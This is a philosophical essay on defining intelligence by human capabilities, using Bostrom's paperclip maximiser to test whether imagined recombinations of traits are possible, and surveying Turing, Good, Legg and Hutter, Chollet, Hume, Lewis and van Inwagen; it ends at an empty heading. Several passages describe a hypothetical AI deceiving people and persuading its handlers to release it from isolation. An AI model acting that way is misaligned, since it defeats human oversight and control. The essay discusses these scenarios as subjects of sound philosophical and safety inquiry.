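# Defining Intelligence by Human Capabilities, and the Objection to Recombining Human Traits

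## What the objection says and the terms it needs

Many definitions of machine intelligence refer to people. Under a *human-referenced definition*, a system is intelligent, or has reached "human level", if it can do what humans can do, and it is "superintelligent" if it does those things much better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, still uses "superintelligent" in this sense, for systems that exceed human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. Such definitions make it easy to describe a mind that nobody has encountered by taking a person and altering a few traits. Critics object that the definitions don't help us decide whether the altered mind could exist. Philosophers, computer scientists and bloggers have each made parts of this objection, but no single author has made all of it. Most of them were arguing about the same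 imagined machine.

### A machine that wants only paperclips

The machine does science as well as the best scientists, writes and talks as well as anyone, and can persuade people of nearly anything. Its only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and it never considers whether that goal is worth having.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described such a machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and called it "perfectly possible". In the same paper, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, and listed creativity in science, wisdom and social skills among his examples.

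The machine in this description has most of the human traits on the list. It has scientific creativity, language, long-range planning and enough social skill to persuade its handlers to release it from an isolated computer, which Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might manage through a text interface alone. It lacks the desire for company, comfort and approval, and the human tendency to want many things at once.

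Moral reflection is harder to classify. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that human cognitive abilities include pondering moral dilemmas, arguing about what makes a good life and examining one's own desires. The post calls it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent proficient at all of these would keep paperclips as its only goal. But if ability is measured by performance, the machine need not lack any of them. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the usual version of the story, in which the machine masters moral philosophy more completely than any human in order to deceive people, but never uses that learning to question its own directive. Such a machine could write an excellent essay on the good life. It would lack only an effect that such thinking sometimes has on people,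 which is to change what they live for. Bostrom treats that effect as a matter of motives, which a machine need not share with humans, while the 2018 post treats it as part of intelligence.

### The objection in five steps

1. A definition of intelligence consists of a list of things that people can do.
2. The list does not say what produces those abilities, or which of them depend on which others.
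3. Someone describes a new mind by striking out some human traits, enlarging others and keeping the rest. (The name for this below is *recombination*.)
4. The argument about that mind works only if the mind is possible, and often only if it is likely.
5. Nothing in the definition shows that it is either.

Bostrom's 2003 paper fits the steps fairly well. He defines superintelligence by performance and leaves the implementation open, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), finds him similarly agnostic in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about the structure of abilities needed to match human performance. His one exception is that corporations and the scientific community do not count as superintelligences, partly because they lack the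 integration of a single intellect. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. The abilities must therefore be integrated in some way, but he does not say how, and one would need to know that before removing any of them.

The paper then describes an alarming case in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This would not be much of a worry if it were merely possible.

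Bostrom gives some support for the claim that the machine would keep its goal, but he does not draw it from the definition. He argues that an agent whose top goal is X will see that coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, so it will not rationally make the change. He adds that this reasoning need not apply to people, who may have competing drives and no top goal. He limits it to a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", which is a premise about what is inside the machine. The fifth step is therefore right about this paper, but it is a weaker claim than it first appears, because an author can still find support outside the definition.

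Other writers take the third step more casually. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes AGI as a model that can replicate human intelligence, then recommends leaving out the human ability to change one's primary goal, because people will build AGI to complete the tasks they give it. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) instead considers keeping human limits. In its example, a company unveils a "human-level" AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913, and its makers explain that most people cannot do so either. The phrase "human level" does not specify which human limits are included along with the abilities.

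### Capability, architecture, separable traits and final goals

Whether one can safely cross an item off depends on how the thing works. A *capability* is something a system can do, such as showing the time, described without saying how the system does it. An *architecture* is the parts of a system and how they work together to produce its capabilities. In a grandfather clock, the parts are a falling weight, a train of gears and a pendulum that paces them. That clock stops keeping time without its pendulum, but a quartz watch doesn't need one. So "a timepiece with no pendulum" may describe a working watch or a broken clock, and we can't tell which just from knowing that timepieces show the time. The Substack writer luccogzest makes a similar point about minds in *Beyond "Is AI Intelligent?"*, arguing that we learn little about how differently a crow's mind and a human's work by calling both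 intelligent.

Two traits are *separable* when a system can have either without the other. Brightness and heat are separable, since an LED lamp is bright but stays fairly cool, and a clothes iron is hot but gives no light. They can't be separated in an old filament bulb, which shines because a current heats the filament. Someone who had seen no other lamp might have concluded that bright light requires a bulb hot enough to burn your fingers.

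The objectors suspect that thinking and wanting are bound together in humans. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, holds that it is "not at all clear" that the attributes of human intelligence can be separated. Defenders of the paperclip machine answer that a machine need not work the way a human does. Both could be right, since traits that are inseparable in humans might be separable in a machine. Recombination does sometimes describe a real machine. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played at a champion's level but could not hold a conversation.

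A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A hotel pianist who would keep playing if the wages stopped has playing as a final goal, while one who would go home does not. The paperclip machine does science only as a means to making paperclips, much as the second pianist plays for the wages. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that this need not make the machine a worse scientist. It can do research well without loving research, but it must understand, at least as well as people do, why certain investigations will later lead to more paperclips.

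### Imaginable, coherent, realisable, likely

Writers on the paperclip machine often conflate four claims: that someone can imagine it, that the idea is coherent, that it is realisable, and that someone is likely to build it. A machine that people are likely to build must be realisable, and a realisable one must be coherent. But being imaginable neither implies coherence nor follows from it, since people can imagine incoherent things and have surely failed to imagine some coherent ones.

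Mathematics has a recent example. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise constraint on how the number of primes fluctuates, and for 167 years anyone could imagine a mathematician announcing a counterexample, down to the press conference. On 20 November 2026, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Two organisations behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, endorsed it the next day. There was never a counterexample to find. People who pictured one had left out the details, and the details would have contained a contradiction. (The proof also means that one part of the paperclip machine, its ability to do first-rate mathematics, no longer takes much imagining.)

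A combination of traits is *coherent* when its full description contains no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) gives the example of Mary, who wore her white dress to the party and could have worn her red one, but could not have worn a dress that is red and green all over. Goals can also be incoherent. Arbital's example is making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time, which nobody could achieve. The goal of making paperclips contains no obvious contradiction. "Understands ethics completely and is never moved by it" may contain a hidden one, depending on what understanding ethics involves, which philosophers disagree about.

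A combination is *realisable* when some physical system could have it. A single glass arch from Lisbon to New York is a coherent idea, but it isn't realisable because no glass would bear the load. The paperclip machine is realisable if some arrangement of matter could have both its capabilities and its one fixed goal. Arbital claims only that at least one such agent exists in the space of possible designs, and treats what a researcher would want to build as a separate matter.

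Most of the practical disagreement is about likelihood. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns in a footnote that a pairing of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice. But in the main text he expects an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to create than one with human-like values. That expectation is a claim about engineering and needs its own evidence. Aaronson grants that the machine could exist, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and now care mostly about heroin, but he thinks that separating intelligence and goals that far normally takes some effort.

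*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, likewise concedes that a genius paperclip-maker exists somewhere among possible minds but denies that realistic training and competition would produce one. Its author accepts the example's point that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but complains that the example also assumes a silly goal would survive the machine's own reflection.

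The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) identifies another assumption, that a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning that all its behaviour would serve one consistent goal. (Coherence of behaviour is different from coherence of a description.) Humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, often undermine their own aims and change them over time.

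Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic have since split the errors of leading current reasoning models into a systematic part, which goes in the same direction each time, and a scattered part, which varies. As tasks got harder and the models reasoned for longer, the scattered part increasingly dominated. This is some evidence against expecting a steady paperclip-maker from present methods, though later models might fail differently. It does not bear on whether such a machine is realisable.

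### Two targets

The objection is to both the definition and the inference people draw from it, and one can be sound even if the other is not.

The complaint against the definition is that a list of abilities explains nothing. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), a reply to four academics who had argued in *Nature* that AI already has it, separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of how anyone could tell that a machine has it. A list may be a poor answer to the first question and still be quite a good answer to the second. A driving test does not explain driving, but examiners can still use it to decide who gets a licence. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the test's separate scores for steering and parking that there could be a driver who parks perfectly and cannot steer.

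Conversely, refuting a definition can leave an argument intact. Bostrom's 2012 paper uses "intelligence" to mean roughly *instrumental intelligence*, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to given goals, rather than a list of human abilities. With that meaning it defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Proving every human-referenced definition worthless would not affect this argument. Arbital similarly argues that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, a definition of "intelligent" that excludes it does not make it any less powerful. The critic has to challenge the premise that such a mind is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judging valid arguments about what is possible generally comes down to whether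 their premises have any justification.

The same objection applies to reassuring arguments. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists among them the view that a very high level of intelligence cannot, in effect, go with immoral goals. One argument for that view is that moral reasoning is on the list of human abilities and people who reason about morals mostly have a conscience, so a machine that reasons better will have a better conscience. This enlarges one human trait and assumes that another grows with it. The paperclip story assumes that the first can grow without the second, and a list of abilities supports neither assumption.

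In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari (2026) draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, rather than relying on a list. In the subtitle, Morari calls the paperclip maximiser "a logical contradiction", which would make it incoherent. But the thesis in Morari's summary is about physically realised intelligence operating in the real world. If that thesis is true, nobody can build the machine, but the idea of it may still be coherent.

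## Definitions of machine intelligence from 1950 to 2019

Morari's definition of intelligence starts from a theory of control, but most writers on intelligent machines have started from human capabilities. This habit goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", although Turing did not want to define intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years a computer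 would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

The game was partly meant to persuade. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, remembered the paper as "propaganda" meant to get philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

The imitation game measures how well a machine passes for a person in typed conversation, including a person's weaknesses. In one sample exchange, a player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gets an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but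 do it so differently from a human that it loses. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Winning is therefore supposed to be sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary.

Turing deliberately left the machine's mechanism open. At first he wanted to allow any engineering technique, even if the engineers could not explain how their machine worked. He then restricted the imitation game to digital computers. This excludes little, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other machine that moves between a finite number of definite states.

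Turing's imitation game also recombines human traits. It keeps a person's intellectual capacities and drops the physical ones, and Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. But he noticed that lacking one trait can contribute to lacking others. Critics listed things they said no machine would ever do, such as enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that did. He wrote that the inability mattered because it contributed to others, such as the difficulty of a person and a machine being friends in the way two people can be. We could not learn about such connections from an interrogator's verdict.

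### From the Dartmouth proposal to superintelligence

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave artificial intelligence its name. It requested funding for ten men to work together for two months. According to Judith Hertog in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, the Rockefeller Foundation gave them half of the $14,000 they wanted.

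McCarthy and colleagues proceeded on the conjecture that people can describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The machines were to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The proposal sets no test or score, and what counts under the last goal changes over time, because a problem is no longer reserved for humans once a machine solves it. The proposal lists mechanisms to try, including networks of artificial neurons and controlled randomness. McCarthy and colleagues guessed that this randomness might be what separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking. They hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of the problems that summer. Working on the problems separately is a sensible way to divide up research, but it doesn't show that a finished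 mind could have some of these abilities without the others.

Three years later Herbert Simon and Allen Newell set the standard for machines as the range of problems people had worked on. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes their forecast that machines would handle the same range in "a visible future".

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, raised the standard from matching people to outperforming them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, "however clever". Good wanted to show that such a machine was worth building soon. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but conceded that "the sign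 is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

In his best-known argument, Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had to add docility as a separate condition because it isn't an intellectual activity, so his definition neither implies it nor rules it out.

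The definition also doesn't specify a mechanism, although most of the monograph is about mechanism. Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. He expected it to have vast artificial neural circuitry that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also thought it "very possible" that natural language, or something analogous to it, is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. If he was right, a machine could not have scientific imagination without language or something like it. Anyone recombining human traits would need to know about such dependencies, and this one comes from Good's theory of how minds work, not from his definition.

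By 2014, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence no longer listed abilities. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes him as defining it as any kind of mind that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". As in 2003, he left the implementation open. He also left open whether such a mind would have conscious experiences, because he was mainly interested in its causes and consequences, and a definition based on performance is reasonable for that purpose.

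The word "virtually" means that a superintelligence may fall short of people in some domains, but the definition does not specify which. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the idea with a chart of 20 hypothetical domains, in which the machine beats humans in all but three. In the case of the paperclip machine, it matters a good deal whether moral judgement could be one of the exceptions.

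### For and against measuring machines by people

Any definition of intelligence has to start from cases that people agree on, and humans are the clearest case. Performance also has the advantage that we can test it without first agreeing on a theory of the mind. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

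Tests of this kind work well on people. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who went on to propose a replacement, report that standard intelligence tests are among the most stable and reliable in psychology and that they predict academic performance. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they explain that people who do well at reasoning also tend to do well at language and spatial tasks, so an examiner can infer something about the rest from a few tasks.

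But that correlation holds for people and need not hold for machines. A program could be a collection of unrelated routines, one for number series, another for patterns of shapes, another for verbal analogies. Legg and Hutter point out that such a program might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) explains why the inference works for people. He argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learnt it with a general ability that could have gone into many other skills. A chess program may have acquired its skill in some other way.

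Arithmetic and memory tasks were once hallmarks of human intelligence but are now trivial for machines. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition, which Chollet quotes, describes AI as the science of getting machines to perform tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". A pocket calculator meets this definition because adding up long columns of numbers requires intelligence in a human, but that doesn't show that the calculator is intelligent. The historian of AI Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet agrees with the critics here, arguing that the intelligence was in the researchers who created the program and that McCorduck's complaint mistakes the product for the process that made it.

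This objection weakens Minsky's definition much more than Good's or Bostrom's. A calculator excels in one domain, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses a separate word, "savant", for such systems. Good's and Bostrom's definitions exclude calculators by requiring the whole range of human capabilities, but they don't explain that range.

Testing other animals is harder, since people devise the tests and may favour their own senses and motives. Rats, for example, learn some kinds of relationship much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a visual test could underestimate a rat's intelligence. There is no obvious alternative standard. Legg and Hutter remark that if we judged animals by their number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Human standards can even give the wrong result for humans. Legg and Hutter describe a person who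 failed a Turing test because a judge thought that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

The complaint that a list of abilities explains nothing holds even for a list written by experts. In one well-known statement, 52 experts defined intelligence as a very general capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. This list leaves open whether something could plan without thinking abstractly, or learn quickly but understand very little. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities like these, and add that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

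### Legg and Hutter's formula

Their alternative has no humans in it, although they got it by looking for what ten psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. Intelligence, on their account, is an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter turned this into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The terms are as follows.

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A program can be π, and so can a person pressing buttons.
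- μ is an environment. It takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1 count, so V is always between 0 and 1.
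- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) turns complexity into a weight. Each extra bit halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted results over all the environments that a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.

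Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's final score.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a test-taker who answered 58 would lose the mark.

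Complexity is different from difficulty here. An intricate world that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is very complex and very easy.

Suppose that there were only three environments, of complexity 2, 3 and 5, and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | V for A | V for B | A's weighted score | B's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
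| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.1125 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0156 |
| Total | | | | | 0.275 | 0.253 |

A is rated more intelligent. Both total 1.9 without the weights, so A leads only because it does well where the weight is greatest. After weighting, A's 0.8 in the third environment adds no more to its score than its 0.2 in the second.

However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a convenient built-in command may describe the second environment more briefly than the first. Suppose this swaps their complexities, so the first now has a complexity of 3 and the second has 2. Then A scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.025, or 0.188, and B scores 0.0625 + 0.225 + 0.0156, or 0.303. B is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

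Legg and Hutter admit that a different description language can change the ranking. A theorem limits how far the complexities can shift to a fixed number of bits, but in this example a shift of one bit was enough to change the ranking. They expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and concede that nobody has found an elegant way to pick the right one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to motivate the definition. Favouring simplicity is a reasonable policy for a learner who knows nothing about its world, but it is less clear why that policy should decide how intelligent the learner is.

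Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Researchers can at best estimate the score from a sample of environments, using a substitute for K.

### Where the goals are

The equation has a term for the agent's behavior but none for its goals. The environment sends the agent a reward with each observation. Two environments could be identical except that one rewards making paperclips and the other rewards melting them down. Both count towards Υ, and a high-scoring agent finds out which one it is in and does what earns reward there. Legg and Hutter chose to treat ability as part of the agent and the goal as part of the environment.

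They acknowledged that this was a simplification, since pain is internal to a person, and that a more accurate framework would place a separate goal system between the agent and the world. But if the agent controlled its own reward, a perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs. They therefore made the goal system part of the environment.

The equation is therefore not evidence that intelligence and goals are separable, because it separates them by construction. Bostrom's instrumental sense of intelligence also leaves goals out. The equation also describes the paperclip machine poorly. A machine that cared only about paperclips would score badly wherever the reward was for something else, unless it saw the reward as a way of getting paperclips. If an agent worked out what the environment rewarded, judged it worthless and stopped, that would be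 a use of its intelligence by the 2018 forum post's account, but the agent would score lower under this measure.

Legg and Hutter care even less than Turing about how a machine works. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine had a high Υ, it would by definition succeed in a huge range of environments, and that they "simply do not care" how. Likewise, they care about understanding and consciousness only so far as these affect performance.

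### Chollet's return to human tasks

Chollet does care how a system came by its performance, because enough built-in knowledge or training data can bring a system to any level of skill on a particular task without showing that it could cope with another. Good had a similar worry in the 1960s about a chess program that might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he thought would be "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, so that the program could not rely on memorised openings.

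Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The measure covers a stated scope of tasks and makes allowance for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand, the first is the more intelligent learner of card games. (This assumes that neither of them had played something similar before.)

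Chollet departs from Legg and Hutter mainly by requiring a stated scope. An agent that learns quickly also does well on their measure, since it starts collecting reward sooner, but they add up its results over every computable environment. For Chollet, a learner is always efficient at learning particular things, because built-in expectations that speed up one kind of learning can slow down another. A learner that expects objects to stay put will pick up billiards fast but may struggle in a world where balls vanish at random. Two learners therefore can't be ranked until someone specifies which tasks count and how much. In the example with three environments, changing the weights alone changed the ranking of A and B.

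Counting all tasks is an odd way to compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, and wonder whether people would score very high on their own measure compared with some learning algorithms. A measure on which people did poorly might be perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't show what most of us want to know when we ask whether a machine is as intelligent as a person. Chollet wants "human-like general intelligence" and fair comparisons with people, which suggests using tasks that people can do.

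Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, relies on a set of starting assumptions as close as he could make them to those people are born with, so that neither humans nor machines have a head start. He presents it as a measure of a human-like form of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems as opposed to stored knowledge. Legg and Hutter had removed people from the definition of intelligence, but Chollet uses them to set its scope. He says so openly, whereas the phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest is meant.

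*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, expresses doubt that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it describes efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Efficiency is also of limited use for the question of recombination, because two systems could learn equally efficiently by quite different means, and it might be possible to remove curiosity from one but not the other.

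### Does removing humans help?

The universal intelligence measure, Υ, only slightly reduces the problem of recombining human traits. It removes the temptation to cross items off a list of human abilities, because it has no such list. But anybody can still write down "an agent with a very high Υ that wants only paperclips". The measure does not help decide whether such an agent could exist, because it contains no information about what an agent is made of and places goals outside the agent.

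Legg and Hutter's definition is precise enough for them to specify exactly the agent with the highest possible Υ, which they call AIXI. It considers every computable environment that it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. The description is complete enough for Hutter to have proved theorems about it, including that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. That is far better evidence of coherence than anyone has for the paperclip machine, whose description leaves out nearly everything. But nobody can build AIXI, the most intelligent agent on the scale, because it would have to compute something that no computer can.

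Legg and Hutter also describe some very simple agents, which are more instructive about removing traits. One game rewards the agent only when it does the opposite of what it did on its previous turn. Their simplest learner keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. In this game every observation is blank, and the table has no record of the agent's own last move, so the agent never learns to alternate. A second learner, whose table covers its last two moves, does learn to alternate. Removing one trait, memory of one's own actions, therefore removes the ability to alternate, and we can explain why. But we know this from the description of the agents' parts, and Υ would show only that one agent scored lower than the other.

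## What it takes to show that an imagined combination is possible

Legg and Hutter could explain why a learner without a record of its own moves never learnt to alternate, because they had specified all its parts. Nobody has specified all the parts of the paperclip machine, so anyone who thinks it possible needs another reason. Philosophers have two general reasons, which they mostly use on other subjects. The first is that separate things can exist without each other, and the second is that we can conceive of the combination without contradiction.

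### Recombining separate things

The first reason goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that "There is no object, which implies the existence of any other", so long as we consider the objects in themselves. He reasoned that distinct ideas are separable, so we can always think of one without the other. For example, we learn from experience that flames are hot, but the idea of a cold flame contains no contradiction.

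David Lewis turned this into a *principle of recombination* in his 1986 book *On the Plurality of Worlds*. His rough version, quoted in Wilson's *Plenitude and Recombination* (2021), says that anything can coexist with anything else, provided they occupy different positions in space and time, and that anything can fail to coexist with anything else. For example, if there could be a dragon and there could be a unicorn, both could exist side by side. Similarly, a talking head could exist without a body if there could be a talking head attached to one.

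Lewis also stated the principle in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. For any part of one world and any part of another, some world contains duplicates of both. For any two separate parts of the same world, some world contains a duplicate of the first without a duplicate of the second. He added the proviso "size and shape permitting", since two very large things might not fit into one space.

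Lewis's principle could support the claim that an imaginary mind's combination of traits is coherent, but it gives no reason to think that the combination is realisable. A real severed head couldn't talk, because it has no lungs to push air through its throat and no heart to supply its brain. Lewis can allow a talking head because other worlds may have other laws of nature.

The principle also rearranges only things that some world already contains. According to Wilson, Lewis concedes in his letters that it does not yield really alien kinds of things, or a value of some magnitude that occurs nowhere else, like a missing shade of blue.

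### Abilities that contain other abilities

Lewis's principle applies to things in different places, such as heads and bodies. Two abilities of one mind need not be in different places, and one may be part of the other. Even philosophers who follow Hume generally accept that a whole can depend on its parts. For example, a brick wall can't exist without bricks, although bricks can exist without forming a wall.

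Hakkarainen (2012), in *A Third Type of Distinction in the Treatise*, finds this difficulty in Hume himself. Hume held that complex perceptions consist of simple ones and that distinct things are separable. The perception of an apple is distinct from the perception of its colour, so the perception of the apple should be able to exist without that of the colour. But removing the colour would make it a different perception. Hakkarainen proposes that a complex perception is only partially distinct from its components.

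The same problem arises with lists of mental abilities, though neither Hume nor Lewis was writing about those. A child may be able to subtract without having learnt long division, but nobody can do long division without subtracting at every stage. So we can remove long division from such a list and keep subtraction, but we can't do the reverse.

However, long division is only one method of dividing. Something can divide without being able to subtract: a slide rule can divide 84 by 7 but cannot subtract 7 from 84. (It divides by subtracting one length from another, but that doesn't help a user who wants to subtract numbers.) So whether two abilities are distinct can depend on the system's architecture, and we cannot determine it from a list of what the system can do.

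People persuade one another partly by working out what the other person wants, so a paperclip machine that persuades in the same way must also have that skill. It is less clear whether the machine could have this skill without having human desires. Understanding a desire might require having had something like it, or it might only require predicting well what people with that desire will do.

### Floating iron and transparent iron

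The second reason to think a combination is possible is that we can conceive of it. Seddon's *Logical possibility* (1972) is an early source of doubt about this inference. *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021), a blog post that sets out Seddon's argument, uses the example of an iron bar floating in water.

Iron is nearly eight times as dense as water. To make the bar float, we could change its atoms, but then they would no longer be iron atoms. Or we could space the same atoms about twice as far apart in every direction, but that would destroy the crystal structure that other properties of the metal depend on. According to the post, either way the bar is no longer iron. Similarly, a meat-eating rabbit would need different teeth and a different gut, then a less conspicuous tail and a lower birth rate, and by then it would not be a rabbit.

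This argument depends partly on what we are willing to call "iron" or "a rabbit", which limits its use against imaginary minds, because the paperclip machine doesn't have to count as a human mind. But the dependence between traits matters whatever we call the result. According to the post, meat digested in a rabbit's gut would be toxic, so an animal with a rabbit's body and new teeth would not survive long.

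Peter van Inwagen developed Seddon's point in a 1998 paper, "Modal Epistemology". His best-known example is a thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light. This seems easy to imagine. We picture a scientist who accepts the Nobel Prize, thanks everyone who helped in the search for transparent iron, and holds up something that looks like glass. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) points out that we could be imagining a hoax or a parody of the ceremony. Nothing in the scene makes the sheet iron. Whether iron can be transparent depends on how its electrons respond to light, which the imagined scene leaves out.

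Van Inwagen argues that people who have only imagined the ceremony do not know whether transparent iron is possible. He does not claim that it is impossible. He starts from the philosopher Stephen Yablo's test, which counts something as conceivable for me if I can imagine a world that I take to make it true. Van Inwagen argues that imagining such a world takes far more detail than philosophers usually provide. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* quotes his example of a naturally purple cow. We would have to know whether there is a suitable purple pigment, and whether DNA could contain instructions for making it and putting it in the coat while still being a cow's DNA.

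He does accept that we know a good deal about what is possible in everyday cases. We know that a table could have been two feet to the left, and that anything actual is possible. He doubts that we know whether, for example, disembodied souls are possible.

Van Inwagen argues that although a contradiction shows that something is impossible, failing to find one in transparent iron does not show that transparent iron is possible. He compares this to a map that marks some islands "uninhabitable", but whose maker doesn't claim to have marked all the uninhabitable ones. It would be rash to move to an island just because it is unmarked. The *Precis* borrows another example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a prime number that is also a prime minister. There could not be such a thing, even though formal logic alone yields no contradiction from the description.

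One might reply that the laws of physics could have been different and allowed transparent iron. Fischer and Leon, in *The Modal-Knowno Problem*, ask how we know that. If the answer is that we can conceive of different laws, the original problem returns. And if all the laws were different, we would need some reason to think that there would still be iron. (The reply would not help the paperclip machine anyway, since people who warn about it are worried about this universe.)

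Fischer and Leon also have a more general argument. For any claim, we can imagine somebody who knows that it is impossible. If the claim is possible, there cannot be such a person, since nobody can know something false. Fischer and Leon do not discuss paperclips, but their argument applies to a genius that wants only paperclips. I can picture such a genius, and I can just as easily picture a cognitive scientist who knows that no such genius could exist. At most one of them is possible, so being easy to picture cannot be enough. This is a problem for Bostrom's later appeal to what one can easily conceive, unless he can add something to it.

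### How much detail is enough?

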